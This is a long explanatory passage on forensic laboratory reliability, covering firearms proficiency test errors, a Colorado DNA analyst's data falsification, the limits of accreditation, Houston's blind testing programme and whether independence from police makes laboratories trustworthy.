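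AFTE appointed a committee to find out what had happened. Its report ruled out swapped samples and found that the examiners had reached the wrong conclusions. Scurich and Albright summarise the reasons examiners gave the committee. Some had assumed that at least one bullet had to match. One, who worked in an accredited laboratory, believed that a new quality manual no longer allowed inconclusive answers, and so reported the definite conclusion that seemed nearest. Others had treated a lack of clear disagreement between the marks as agreement. The committee recommended better test methods and better training in laboratory policy.

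Scurich and Albright commend the committee for this work, but think it blamed examiners for faults in the test and in the discipline. They point out that the participants did not all take the same test. One committee member bought two kits and judged that the bullets in one had enough marks for a definite conclusion, while those in the other did not. CTS has to produce hundreds of bullets for each test, and Murphy, an FBI examiner, concedes in the slides *CTS Error Rates, 1992–2005* (2024) that CTS can't reproduce them all precisely. Murphy infers that some inconclusive answers may be justified. That seems right, but poorly marked bullets can't excuse the 161 false positives, because an examiner who sees too few marks should not report a match.

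The expectation of a match is harder to blame on either the examiners or the test alone. Examiners had shown the same habit on an earlier test, where one with more than 30 years' experience admitted assuming that every questioned sample had a match among the known ones. An examiner who assumes this has made a mistake, but a test can encourage the assumption, and police requests may too. Scurich and Albright quote one kind of submission form that reads, "Please match these bullets to this gun".

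The 19.2% figure isn't a casework error rate either. Nobody has shown that these bullets were as hard to compare as the ones police usually submit. The test also included no true matches, so an examiner who answered "no" every time would have scored perfectly, and no one can use it to calculate how much weight an identification deserves. But the result undermines the reassuring 1% figure. The earlier tests were so easy that careful and careless examiners could both pass, and the first sign of a difference came when CTS sent out bullets that were harder to compare.

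### Verification by a colleague who knows the conclusion

Laboratories rely on a second examiner to catch such mistakes. One participant who reported a false positive on the 2023 test told AFTE's committee that a qualified colleague had verified the answer "independently, but not blinded". The colleague knew the first conclusion and agreed without further discussion.

In non-blind verification, the second examiner knows what the first one concluded. Scurich and Albright know of only one study comparing blind and non-blind verification in firearms work, which used real cases at a European laboratory. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times as high when that examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. If non-blind verifiers disagreed in two cases out of 100, for example, blind verifiers would disagree in about nine. The difference was larger when the first examiner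 had a higher professional status than the second.

Because these were real cases, nobody knew the right answers, so the study can't show that blind verifiers were more accurate. Some of the extra disagreements may have been the second examiner's own mistakes. But the study shows that agreement depended partly on knowing the conclusion, and the effect of status suggests that verifiers deferred to senior examiners. If senior examiners were just right more often, blind colleagues would have agreed with them more often too. A non-blind verifier's signature is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

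Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" when it gives the impression that two people reached a conclusion separately, and they want laboratories to abandon it. They may be too harsh on review by colleagues, since someone who knows the conclusion can still notice a skipped step or a missing number, as two colleagues did in Colorado.

### Yvonne Woods

Yvonne Woods worked for the Colorado bureau for 29 years and was one of its most admired DNA scientists. She took on complex and unsolved cases, worked long hours of overtime, and by one former manager's account completed about twice as many cases as the next most productive scientist. *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024) describes what she did and who noticed. Hassenstab was an assistant director of the same bureau, and many witnesses were recalling events from years earlier, but a Kansas Bureau of Investigation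 agent joined the inquiry, and much of the account rests on laboratory data.

Before trying to obtain a DNA profile, an analyst measures how much DNA a sample contains and how much of it is male. The instrument reports a quantity and the number of copying cycles it needed to detect the DNA, and one of these numbers cannot exist without the other. Alongside the evidence, the analyst runs a reagent blank, a tube that contains the chemicals but no sample. DNA in the blank may mean the batch is contaminated, and the analyst has to investigate before going on. Unexpected DNA turned up in a blank a couple of times a month, and each investigation took time.

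Woods avoided this work by editing the spreadsheet that held the instrument's results. She deleted numbers or replaced them with much lower ones, so that a blank looked clean. The laboratory's reviewers suspected that she had also diluted or replaced some of the blanks. In eight of the cases that the laboratory had listed by February 2024, she had deleted the figure for male DNA in a sample from a female victim. The report then wrongly stated that there was no male DNA, when there was an amount too small to interpret. A later comparison with a suspect might still have been possible, but a detective reading the report would have had no reason to ask for one.

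In March 2014 a colleague reviewing one of Woods's batches saw a cycle count with no quantity beside it. She recalled telling the DNA technical leader, the scientist responsible for the quality of the DNA work, who had Woods correct the data and finish the test. Nobody filed an incident report, and the technical leader later said she did not remember the conversation. In 2016 the same colleague asked managers for more thorough reviews of this kind of data. She said they did not receive the idea well.

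On Friday 20 July 2018 another reviewer found empty cells in a batch that included evidence from an unsolved murder. She exported the original data from the instrument and found the missing numbers. She refused to approve the batch, and on Monday she reported the matter. According to one manager's notes, she said a colleague had caught Woods deleting data in 2014.

Managers took Woods off casework, and the technical leader checked Woods's other batches from that year, about 18 in all, and found nothing more. Some managers suspected that Woods had deleted the numbers on purpose, but they treated the episode as an isolated result of stress, and she returned to casework in November. The official incident report stayed nearly blank until 2021, when the technical leader was leaving the bureau. Managers then filled it in and closed it, noting that there had been no further instances.

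In April 2023 the bureau's laboratories passed an on-site assessment and renewed their accreditation. That September an intern began a research project on whether certain swabs from sexual assault kits were worth testing. While entering figures from old cases, the intern noticed that a 2018 case analyzed by Woods had a cycle count for male DNA but no quantity. Within ten days the laboratory had found more than 30 cases with apparently deleted data. The bureau put Woods on leave, and she retired in November in place of disciplinary action.

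The number of cases with problems rose during the review, from 652 in January 2024. *The CO Forensics Expert Who Pleaded Guilty to Mishandling Data Was Just Sentenced* (Curtis, 2026) reports 1,045, roughly one in ten of the more than 10,000 cases Woods had worked on. Many of the alterations concerned the blanks and not the evidence, so this is not a rate of false results, but nobody could rely on the results in those cases without checking them.

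Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to perjury, attempting to influence a public servant, forgery and cybercrime, and prosecutors dropped dozens of other counts. On 8 September a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison. According to the Associated Press' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026), prosecutors had to review hundreds of cases, and courts vacated at least one murder conviction because of her misconduct.

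The state also set aside about $7.4 million for retesting and prosecutors' reviews. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor found that DNA testing slowed sharply in 2023 and 2024, largely because scientists were rechecking old cases. The average sexual assault case took 450 days in June 2025. By January 2026 it took 190 days, still more than three times the 60-day goal in state law.

### Which check should have caught her?

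Proficiency tests were unlikely to catch bad work like Woods's because they measure whether analysts can get the right answer when they try. Analysts make very few errors on announced DNA tests. Coble, Kalafut and Buckleton (2022) quote a draft NIST review's count of 18 false positives and 80 false negatives among 110,408 possible responses. Woods's colleagues thought her knowledgeable and experienced, and she had every reason to do a test properly. She dishonestly skipped laborious steps when she thought no one would look.

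Internal audits checked Woods's casework, but only at three to five cases per scientist. The small sample may not have mattered much. If one in ten of her cases was affected and the auditors picked five at random, they would have had a 41% chance of picking at least one affected case in a single audit, and a chance above 99% over ten audits. But they would have been reading the spreadsheet she had edited. In the largest group of cases, 443 of those listed by February 2024, she had changed a number rather than deleted it, so there was no gap to notice.

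The technical leader's 2018 review had a similar weakness. One manager believed that Woods kept the correct data on a shared drive, edited a copy, and put the edited copy into the case files. The technical leader appears to have checked the shared drive. To find the alterations, she would have had to open the case files, perhaps 180 of them, or compare the files with the data on the instrument.

Technical review, in which a second scientist checks the data and conclusions before a report goes out, came closest to being a reliable check. It worked in 2014 and 2018, but it depended on individual reviewers being alert. The review procedure had twelve questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions, but it did not tell reviewers to compare the spreadsheet with the instrument's own record. The 2018 reviewer said she had made that comparison only once, and did so because she already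 distrusted Woods. She then suggested exporting the instrument's results in a form harder to edit. The laboratory did not adopt the idea, and the technical leader later recalled wondering whether it was an overreaction.

Two other practices weakened technical review. Woods could have files removed from the case system by asking a friendly administrator in a chat message, which left little trace. Reviewers also had some choice over whose work they reviewed. One scientist who distrusted Woods avoided reviewing her cases, and the 2018 reviewer never checked her batch notes again. Her work therefore went to colleagues who trusted her more and were less likely to find a problem.

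In 2018 a reviewer caught Woods in one afternoon by looking at data she had not edited. This doesn't support what a manager told the investigators, that a quality system will never catch a deceitful person who knows how to get round it. The response failed. Managers had a record of an earlier incident, a suspicion that she had acted deliberately, and a suggested remedy, but they still concluded that the matter was closed. The laboratory later deleted old data from the instrument as routine maintenance, so in 2023 its reviewers could not fully reconstruct her work.

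The accreditor could not reasonably have discovered that Woods was editing spreadsheets, but it might have discovered how badly the laboratory had handled the 2018 incident. ISO/IEC 17025 requires timely, well-documented corrective action, and the bureau's own policy required managers to identify a specific cause and set a timeline. An assessor needed no knowledge of DNA to see that a report of deleted data had remained almost empty for nearly three years. But the bureau was producing more than 300 incident reports a year, and the assessors would have had to pick that one to review.

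The laboratory's managers were also reassured by clean audits. One said the technical leader got good performance reviews partly because audits of her section consistently produced "no findings". This is close to what Power described, where passing inspections substitutes for evidence about the work itself. In April 2025, well after the scandal broke, the laboratories passed again. The only nonconformity the assessors recorded was that the bureau had let more than 18 months pass between internal audits of its DNA work at every site. They closed it after receiving a corrective action report and an emailed schedule for audits in July 2026.

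### The outside assessment of 2025

The state then hired a consulting firm, Forward Resolutions, to examine the laboratory system. The firm interviewed 136 staff members and 29 outsiders, including prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers. Its *Forensic Services Audit and Assessment Report* (2025) attributes much of the trouble to the laboratory's former leaders. Staff said those leaders valued quantity above thoroughness and treated high producers as stars. Employees who raised concerns felt ignored, and some feared retaliation if they challenged a favoured colleague.

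This explanation fits the events of 2014 and 2018, though people interviewed after a scandal may remember the old managers less kindly. The firm recommended letting all staff read incident reports. That might have helped scientists who knew about separate incidents to connect them. In 2018, at least two managers involved in the response said they had never heard about the 2014 events.

Forward Resolutions did not review Woods's cases, and some of its reassurance is weak evidence. It stressed that the overwhelming majority of outsiders it interviewed had confidence in the laboratory's results. But judges and prosecutors can't see an altered spreadsheet, and most of them would presumably have said the same in 2022. The firm also concluded that the Colorado laboratories were "not an outlier" nationally. If that is right, other laboratories may have the same weaknesses, but a single scandal can't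 show how many of them have analysts like Woods.

### What accreditation is for

Accreditation still benefits the public because an accredited laboratory has written methods, a record of who handled each item, a training programme and a procedure for reporting mistakes. FBI hair examiners testified for decades without written standards for what they could say, and requiring such standards would have made it easier to hold them to account. In Colorado, stored records allowed reviewers to go back to 2008 and trace many of the alterations. A laboratory with worse records might never have learned how far the problem went.

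Accreditation's defenders don't claim that it proves every result correct. Forward Resolutions says that accreditation doesn't guarantee against error, methodological limitations or intentional misconduct, and that it applies to the laboratory and does not certify individual scientists. Scurich and Albright similarly compare proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument. Passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field, but failing is a good reason not to trust them. In this respect, both checks resemble the weak safety check in the earlier example.

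The problem arises when a laboratory presents its accreditation to outsiders as evidence of something the assessment doesn't measure. Forward Resolutions does this itself when it says accreditation signifies that a laboratory "consistently produces reliable and valid results". An assessor who doesn't know the right answers cannot establish that. To find out whether accreditation makes results more reliable, researchers would have to give accredited and unaccredited laboratories the same test cases and compare their errors.

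Laboratories also have a strong incentive to keep their accreditation. If the Colorado bureau lost its accreditation, it would have to stop testing immediately, and every local DNA laboratory in the state would suffer because the bureau manages Colorado's part of the national DNA database. Regaining accreditation often takes several years. Managers facing such a penalty will be careful about whatever the assessors inspect, and assessors may hesitate to impose it.

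When the bureau announced the investigation of Woods in November 2023, its press release described the laboratory as accredited under ISO 17025 and "committed to quality and transparency". It added, correctly, that the laboratory had been re-accredited that year. The assessors had granted the renewal while Woods was still working there.

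## What does blind testing show that announced testing cannot?

Courts and detectives rely on work that analysts do without expecting anyone to check the answer. Blind testing is an attempt to measure that work by hiding test items among real cases.

If analysts do worse on hidden tests than on announced ones, their announced scores overstate how reliable their casework is. The two kinds of test are hard to compare fairly because hidden samples usually differ from announced ones in other ways too.

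### Evidence from other laboratories

In 1977 LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues published a national study in which laboratories received some samples they knew to be tests and others that looked like routine submissions. The laboratories made both false positives and false negatives more often on the disguised samples, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019).

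Reilly (1999), in *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, compared New York laboratories' results on announced tests with their routine identifications of the same fungi in patients' specimens. The test results came from 188 laboratories between 1982 and 1994, and the routine identifications came from 88 of those laboratories. Error rates were similar for the yeast *Candida albicans*, but significantly higher in routine work for two related yeasts and for other common fungi that cause disease.

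Laboratories had good reason to take extra care with the announced samples, because regulators penalised wrong answers. The announced samples were also ideal specimens that the organisers had grown in the best conditions. Reilly's comparison can't separate these two explanations, but either would give a doctor reason to discount the announced scores.

*Performance in Proficiency Testing* (1995), by Rej of New York State's health department, reported smaller gaps. Laboratories measuring blood gases averaged 91.6% on four sets of posted samples and 87.6% on a set brought by an unannounced inspector. They could recalibrate their equipment before opening a posted sample but not while an inspector waited. Staff still knew that the inspector's samples were a test, so the gap shows only the effect of having no time to prepare.

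Rej also describes a better design, which used patients' blood serum. Inspectors collected leftover portions of samples that a laboratory had already analysed, and the state measured them again by a more accurate method. The laboratory could not have made a special effort, because it had finished the work before the inspector came. More than 200 laboratories supplied results. For theophylline, a drug for asthma, every laboratory rated substandard in announced tests was also substandard on patients' samples, and 94% of those rated sound were sound on patients' samples. For cholesterol, 88% of patients' results fell within 10% of the correct value, against about 85% in announced tests.

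Announced tests can therefore predict routine work well, at least where an instrument does most of the measuring. Identifying a fungus leaves more room for care and judgement, and comparing bullets by eye probably leaves more still. Rej adds that test samples and patients' samples are handled in nearly the same way only during the analysis and the calculation of the result. Announced tests seldom reveal mistakes in labelling, logging or reporting, which can harm a patient or a defendant as much as mistakes in the analysis.

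### How Houston hides a test

The Houston Forensic Science Center began including blind tests in its toxicology work in September 2015 and had extended the practice to six disciplines by 2018. It still gives its analysts the announced tests that accreditation requires.

The center's quality division runs the programme. The division is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to senior management. Its staff first studied what the police usually send, how officers package it and how they word their requests. For each fake case, they get a real case number from the police records system, an invented name from a name-generator website, and an address in the city from an online map.

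They then make or obtain the evidence. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the vendor's label, and seal the tubes in the same kit that officers use. For a drugs case, they use seized drugs that the police were about to destroy, and supervisors analyse them beforehand.

Fingerprints need more preparation, because examiners search for a match in a database. The administrators of the local database let the center enter five sets of staff members' prints under aliases. A volunteer touches a clean surface, and quality staff dust the print, lift it with tape and stick it to a police card, with a sketch of where an officer supposedly found it. The fake crimes are always ones such as burglary and car theft, for which examiners search only the local database, because the state and federal databases hold the volunteers' prints under their real names.

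Most of the evidence then enters by the same route as real evidence. Staff take it to the police property room, where it gets a bar code and waits until someone requests an analysis. The request carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. Quality staff tell the officer about the test so that a confused reply to an analyst's call does not reveal it. Since 2017, the laboratory's case-management software has been able to hide which cases are tests from everyone outside the quality division.

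By 2018 the center was aiming for hidden tests to equal about 5% of each section's completed cases. That meant 30 drug cases, 14 toxicology cases and only one firearms case a month.

### What the hidden cases found

Hundl and colleagues report the results up to the end of 2018.

| Section | Submitted | Completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 396 | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 291 | 284 | 31 |
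| Fingerprint comparison | 120 | 107 | 1 |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 44 | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms comparison | 26 | 25 | 3 |
| Firearms blind verification | 41 | 40 | not applicable |
| DNA and body fluids | 36 | 16 | 0 |
| Digital, audio and video | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 973 | 901 | 51 |

Analysts recognised 51 of 861 hidden tests, or about 6%, including about one in nine drug cases and three of the 25 firearms cases. The total excludes the 40 blind verifications, because the second examiners knew they were taking part in a check.

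Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was neater than a police officer's, so quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold one. An examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called the case a test, although she had never examined that gun.

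Analysts who spot a test get a coffee shop gift card, and those who wrongly report a real case as a test pay a dollar. Without the reward, analysts might not report their suspicions, and the quality division would not learn what to fix. But Hundl and colleagues concede that the reward has made analysts hyperaware of the programme. The count of 51 also excludes anyone who suspected a test but didn't report it.

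Blind testing may also make analysts more careful, since any case could be a test. Hundl and colleagues cite an experimental study by Cowan and Koppl (2011) which suggested that blind testing can cut errors by as much as 46%, depending on the test-taker's bias and the penalties for mistakes. If blind testing does make analysts more careful, Houston's results partly reflect that care, and a laboratory without blind tests shouldn't assume its own results would be the same.

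Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, and they attribute every unexpected result to the preparation of the test. In one case, quality staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst reported both drugs. That explanation is credible, but any laboratory could be tempted to blame the sample, so an outsider would want to see the evidence each time.

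The programme also found weaknesses that a vendor's test would have missed. In one drugs case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work as well, and the analysis went ahead without it. The laboratory then added a third check. In another case, an analyst captured only some of the text messages on a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions.

Blind verification produced the most disagreement. In eight of the 40 cases, the two firearms examiners reached different conclusions on some item and had to discuss it. In the mock cases that Neuman and colleagues analysed, the second examiner could ordinarily see the first one's notes. They found only one documented disagreement over a comparison in the period after the laboratory adopted its policy on such disputes in 2018, which covers at least 26 cases. Managers chose which cases to verify blind,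 and the numbers are small, but the difference is consistent with the European study of blind verification.

By the programme's tenth anniversary in September 2025, the quality division had submitted 4,078 blind cases and spent roughly 5,000 hours creating the evidence, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2025). That is about an hour and a quarter per case. The quality director also told the board that the blind cases had helped confirm a manufacturing defect in Qiagen supplies, which had slowed the center's DNA work that year.

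### No false matches, and few definite answers

The firearms results matter most for the dispute over error rates. Neuman and colleagues analysed 51 mock cases involving 11 examiners from December 2015 to June 2021. The table counts comparisons between a known source and items with enough marks to compare.

| | Same gun, bullets | Same gun, cartridge cases | Different guns, bullets | Different guns, cartridge cases |
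|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 83 | 184 | 0 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 109 | 10 | 59 | 47 |
| Elimination | 0 | 0 | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 192 | 194 | 72 | 71 |

Examiners made no false identification in 143 comparisons between different guns, and no false elimination in 386 comparisons from the same gun. But they called 106 of the 143 inconclusive, which leaves 37 definite answers.

Examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons between different guns, so the upper 95% bound on how often such a comparison leads to a false identification is 2.1%. PCAST would leave out the inconclusives. The remaining 37 correct answers give an upper bound of 7.8%, which is also useful because it applies to how often examiners are wrong when they give a definite answer about such a pair.

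Both bounds are too low because the comparisons were not independent. One mock case contained 41 items, and a single bullet could appear in several comparisons. It is more cautious to treat each case as a single trial. At least two of the 51 cases contained items from only one gun, so at most 49 could have produced a false identification. That puts the upper bound at about 6% of such cases, or higher if there were fewer than 49.

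Examiners identified 69% of the same-gun pairs. If they falsely identified 2.1% of the different-gun pairs, an identification would have a likelihood ratio of about 33. The ratio for the FBI/Ames bullets was 109, and Houston has too few results to confirm or contradict that figure.

Neuman and colleagues emphasise that there were no "hard errors", but do not clearly state the false positive rate or how uncertain it is. They also report that 40.3% of comparisons with a true answer of identification or elimination were inconclusive. The denominator includes 29 items, such as bullet fragments, that examiners rightly judged unfit to compare. Excluding them raises the figure to 42.5%. The correction is small, but a court would need separate results for same-gun and different-gun pairs, as in the table above.

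Those results also show a weakness, despite the clean record. When the items came from the same gun, examiners identified 95% of cartridge cases but only 43% of bullets. All 13 bullet eliminations relied on class characteristics, and none on individual marks. Neuman and colleagues explain that an elimination requires stronger evidence because a worn barrel or different ammunition can make one gun leave different marks. The examination is therefore unlikely to clear a defendant whose pistol is the same model as the murder weapon.

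Nobody can now work out how many of the 225 inconclusive answers reflected poor marks and how many reflected excessive caution. The firearms section's own managers judged the evidence before submission and the answers afterwards, so the examiners' bosses were grading them. The managers usually had an idea of which items would be inconclusive, but Neuman and colleagues admit that the managers did not consistently write it down. The center also could not determine the right answer for 12 other comparisons, because staff had not marked the bullets with the ultraviolet pen or the ink had rubbed off. Recording the source and the expected answer in advance would fix both problems with little effort.

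### Fingerprints, and the database behind them

In black-box studies, examiners are usually given two prints to compare. In Houston, examiners had to judge whether a print was good enough to search, run the search and consider the candidates the computer returned. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley studied how well this whole process worked. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), a research centre at Iowa State University, summarises their results in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*.

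Over two years, the quality division planted 376 prints in 144 cases. Examiners made no false matches, which gives an upper bound on the false match rate of about 0.8% per print if the prints are independent. When the database returned the right candidate, examiners missed it only twice. But for 41% of the prints, they reported no match although the person who left the print was in the database.

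Most of those misses began when the computer did not list the right person among its top ten candidates. It did so only 41.7% of the time, against the 53.4% that the researchers expected from the quality of the prints. Examiners reached the correct result for 67.7% of the prints that a software tool rated "good", and for 31.0% of those it rated "ugly".

Hundl and colleagues describe a rule that counted a fingerprint case as satisfactory if the right name never appeared on the computer's candidate list. That is fair to the examiner, who can't identify someone the computer has not suggested, but a detective who is told there was no match still gets the wrong answer. An "all satisfactory" result was therefore possible even if the system often missed people in its own files. If the public saw both that result and the misses, it would trust a match from this laboratory more and a report of no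 match much less.

### When examiners recognise the test

Blind testing also shows how examiners behave when they spot a test. People often act differently when they know someone is watching, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. Nicholas Scurich, the critic of inconclusive answers, worked with Houston's director Peter Stout and others on a 2025 paper that looked for this effect in the center's firearms data. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes the paper and the argument that followed.

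There were already hints that examiners answer "inconclusive" more often in tests than in casework. In a 2022 survey, firearms examiners reported calling about 20% of their casework inconclusive, while the rate in some studies was above 50%. But survey answers may be inaccurate, and study items may be harder than real ones. Mock cases in Houston allowed a closer comparison, because the same examiners had recognised some as tests and not others. Scurich and colleagues found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew that the case was a test, which would raise an inconclusive rate of 40% to about 57%.

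The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror greatly overstated the result when he wrote in a letter to the journal that it "refutes the validity of the entire enterprise of the black-box studies". Only three of the 11 examiners had recognised tests, and the tests they recognised were not a random sample. The clues that gave a test away, such as an unusually clean bullet or an old gun, may also have affected how easy the marks were to compare. Stout himself told Undark that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 examiners nationwide. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, complained that setting one laboratory's tests against national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". The journal's editor said he had begun an investigation after receiving concerns about the paper.

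A randomised experiment would be more convincing. Quality staff could give the same mock evidence to many examiners, tell half that it is a test, and compare the answers. If the effect is real, examiners are less cautious in casework than in black-box studies, and the published error rates may understate errors in real cases. But examiners made no false identifications in Houston's mock cases, although most didn't know they were being tested, so there is no evidence yet that less cautious answers lead to more errors.

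### What a hidden case can't reveal

Hidden tests are poor at detecting an individual examiner's rare errors. An examiner who makes a serious mistake in one case out of 50 and gets two hidden tests a year has only about an 18% chance of failing at least one over five years. A drug analyst, who gets many more tests, is much easier to assess.

The planted cases may also be easier than the hardest real ones. Stout told Undark that his staff were still working out how to make bullets look as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall. Hundl and colleagues used DNA from one person at a time, so success on those samples is weak evidence of how well analysts handle the mixtures that PCAST found hardest to validate. The fingerprint cases involve only property and nonviolent crimes, so they don't test how examiners behave when detectives are pressing for a murder arrest. But Neuman and colleagues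 deliberately chose difficult firearms comparisons, so their rate of inconclusives may be higher than in casework.

Hidden tests can miss misconduct because they compare a reported answer with the right one, so an analyst who skips steps or alters records passes if the answer is still correct. In 2025 an internal review at the Houston center found that a crime scene investigator had not taken the required notes while processing a vehicle and had added details later without dating them. The center dismissed the investigator for dishonesty and notified lawyers in the affected cases. Hidden tests did not cover crime scene work, and even if they had, the finished notes might have looked correct. In Colorado, a planted sample with a trace of male DNA might have exposed the analyst's deletions, but it could not have made her managers act on them.

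Hidden cases also wait in the same queue as real ones. In September 2025, Houston's firearms section had a growing backlog and five experienced examiners, three of whom had to spend time training new ones. Charts in the January edition of Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) indicate that the quality division submitted 12 firearms test cases in 2025 and examiners analysed one. The May edition of *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) shows that they completed one in March and none in April. The center was still submitting firearms tests on schedule but learning very little from them.

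### Why so few laboratories do it

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that several national organisations have recommended testing analysts without their knowledge. But Neuman and colleagues knew of few forensic laboratories that had done so and published the results.

The materials for hidden tests were cheap in Houston, although cost is the usual objection to hidden testing. Figures from Hundl and colleagues for 2018 add up to about $30,000 for hidden tests and $28,000 for announced ones. Nearly all the money for hidden tests went on blood samples for toxicology. The firearms section spent nothing on supplies for hidden tests and $2,245 on announced ones. Staff time is the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues think a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time people, which a laboratory with ten employees would struggle to provide.

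A laboratory also can't run blind tests alone. Houston's laboratory needed the police to supply case numbers, drugs, guns, access to the property room and the use of officers' names. It had to keep fake evidence out of national databases, where it might mislead investigators elsewhere. Staff package firearms evidence as if the police had already entered it in the national ballistics database, and a list of staff DNA profiles stops analysts from uploading profiles from the fake evidence.

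Directors probably also have a less respectable reason to avoid blind testing. Announced tests already satisfy the accreditor, and a director who looks for hidden errors may have to disclose them to defence lawyers. Hundl and colleagues offer directors an incentive to run blind tests, which is that analysts can cite the results when they testify.

They advise winning over the police and the staff early, starting with small batches in one section, and sharing procedures with other laboratories. They also suggest that laboratories exchange test materials, which would spread the cost. An exchange would also supply unfamiliar guns, since examiners can't recognise a pistol from another city's collection.

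Pooling results across laboratories may be the only way to get a useful error rate for firearms. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of definite answers about different-gun pairs are wrong, researchers would need about 300 such answers without an error. Houston collected 37 in five and a half years, so it would need about 44 years alone. Ten laboratories working at the same pace could do it in four or five years, or somewhat longer if they accounted for related comparisons. But the statistician Alicia Carriquiry told Undark that federal funders cancelled grants for this kind of analysis in 2024.

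## Does independence from the police make a laboratory trustworthy?

In 2009, a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended removing public forensic laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. Washington, D.C., opened an independent laboratory in 2012, and Houston did the same in 2014. The Houston laboratory became known for its blind tests, while the Washington laboratory lost its accreditation in 2021 after managers overruled their examiners and reported a conclusion that the evidence did not support.

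Laboratories can be independent in four ways, and each guards against a different failure. Independent governance means police and prosecutors do not choose the laboratory's director or set its priorities, so staff don't answer to bosses who want convictions. Independent funding means nobody with a stake in the results can cut the laboratory's income over an unwelcome one. Independence of information means examiners don't learn facts about a case, such as a confession, that could sway how they read the marks. Independent oversight means an outside body can demand records, investigate and publish its findings, which makes errors harder to hide.

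At most, these measures remove reasons for a competent examiner to go wrong, or for managers to keep quiet when one does, but none of them makes an examiner better at comparing bullets.

### What examiners know about the case

Contextual bias occurs when information that should have no bearing on a judgment influences it. Albright and colleagues give the example of a fingerprint examiner who sees photographs of mutilated murder victims and unconsciously accepts a weaker resemblance as a match.

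The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues tested this in 2006. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case years before. They told the examiners, who did not recognise the pairs, that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original answer. The sample was very small, and examiners sometimes change their answers without such a prompt, but four changes out of five is a lot.

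In 2011 Dror and the geneticist Greg Hampikian gave a mixed DNA sample from a rape case in Georgia to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts had known about it and reported that the suspect could have contributed to the mixture. Twelve of the 17 excluded the suspect as a contributor, four called the result inconclusive and one agreed with the original analysts. The cause of the disagreement is uncertain here too, because the two groups may also have followed different rules for interpreting mixtures.

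Context may make examiners more accurate, as some practitioners argue, and still make their identifications weaker evidence at trial. Suppose an examiner who sees only the marks identifies 60% of same-source prints and 0.5% of different-source prints, a likelihood ratio of 120. Told that the suspect has confessed, the examiner accepts weaker agreement and identifies 75% and 3%. If nine in ten suspects who confess left the print, then among 1,000 of them the examiner makes 675 correct identifications instead of 540. But the expected number of false identifications rises from 0.5 to three, and the likelihood ratio falls to 25. Jurors who also hear about the confession count it twice, once directly and once through the examiner, and people who confessed falsely are most at risk.

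Albright and colleagues report that Bill Thompson reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed probability model. He found that irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

Laboratories can take simple precautions to shield examiners from biasing information. One person can deal with the detectives and pass on only what the comparison requires, such as the surface a print came from. Examiners can also record the features of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's, which would have exposed the backward reasoning in the Mayfield case. A police laboratory can take both precautions, and independence from the police does not ensure that a laboratory takes either.

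### Houston

The Houston police ran the city's crime laboratory until 2014. In late 2002, after a local television station questioned the laboratory's work, outside auditors found such serious faults that the police closed its DNA section. The city later hired an independent investigator, Michael Bromwich. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Texas Review Finds Severe and Pervasive Problems in DNA Testing*, a review of more than 1,100 cases from 1987 to 2002 found problems in more than two dozen, including three death penalty cases. Bromwich's last report, in 2007, also covered earlier work. In the Innocence Project's *New tests urged in audit of Houston lab*, he calls the laboratory's blood typing from 1980 to 1992 "generally unreliable".

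The laboratory had improved before it became independent of the police. Houston Police Department's *PD Response to Final Report by the Independent Investigator* (2007) quotes Bromwich as finding that it had "made significant progress in shedding its troubled past", and notes that it already had national accreditation. The police had an interest in quoting his kinder passages, but the judgment was his. Intense outside scrutiny therefore seems to have produced some reform seven years before the laboratory's governance changed.

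The city created a separate corporation in 2012, and it took over the work on 3 April 2014. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors* describes a nine-member board that the mayor appoints and the city council confirms, and whose monthly meetings are open to the public. The board has the equivalent of about 1.3 full-time staff and can see the laboratory's records without going through management.

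This arrangement makes the center independent of the police chief but not of the city's politicians, who also run the police. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the mayor and council chose the successor to a board member who stepped down because of ill health. The council also controls much of the center's money. Community Impact's *Houston approves additional $1.95M for Houston Forensic Science Center* (2023) reports that the council added $1.95 million to an earlier $3 million, which included $900,000 for firearms training and technology. A council that disliked the center's findings could give it less money.

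The center's control over its work is still growing. Stout and Castillo (2026) told a council committee in April that receiving and preserving evidence was moving from the police to the center, though the police would still decide when to dispose of it. Stout and Castillo expect the change to bring better evidence and less risk for the police.

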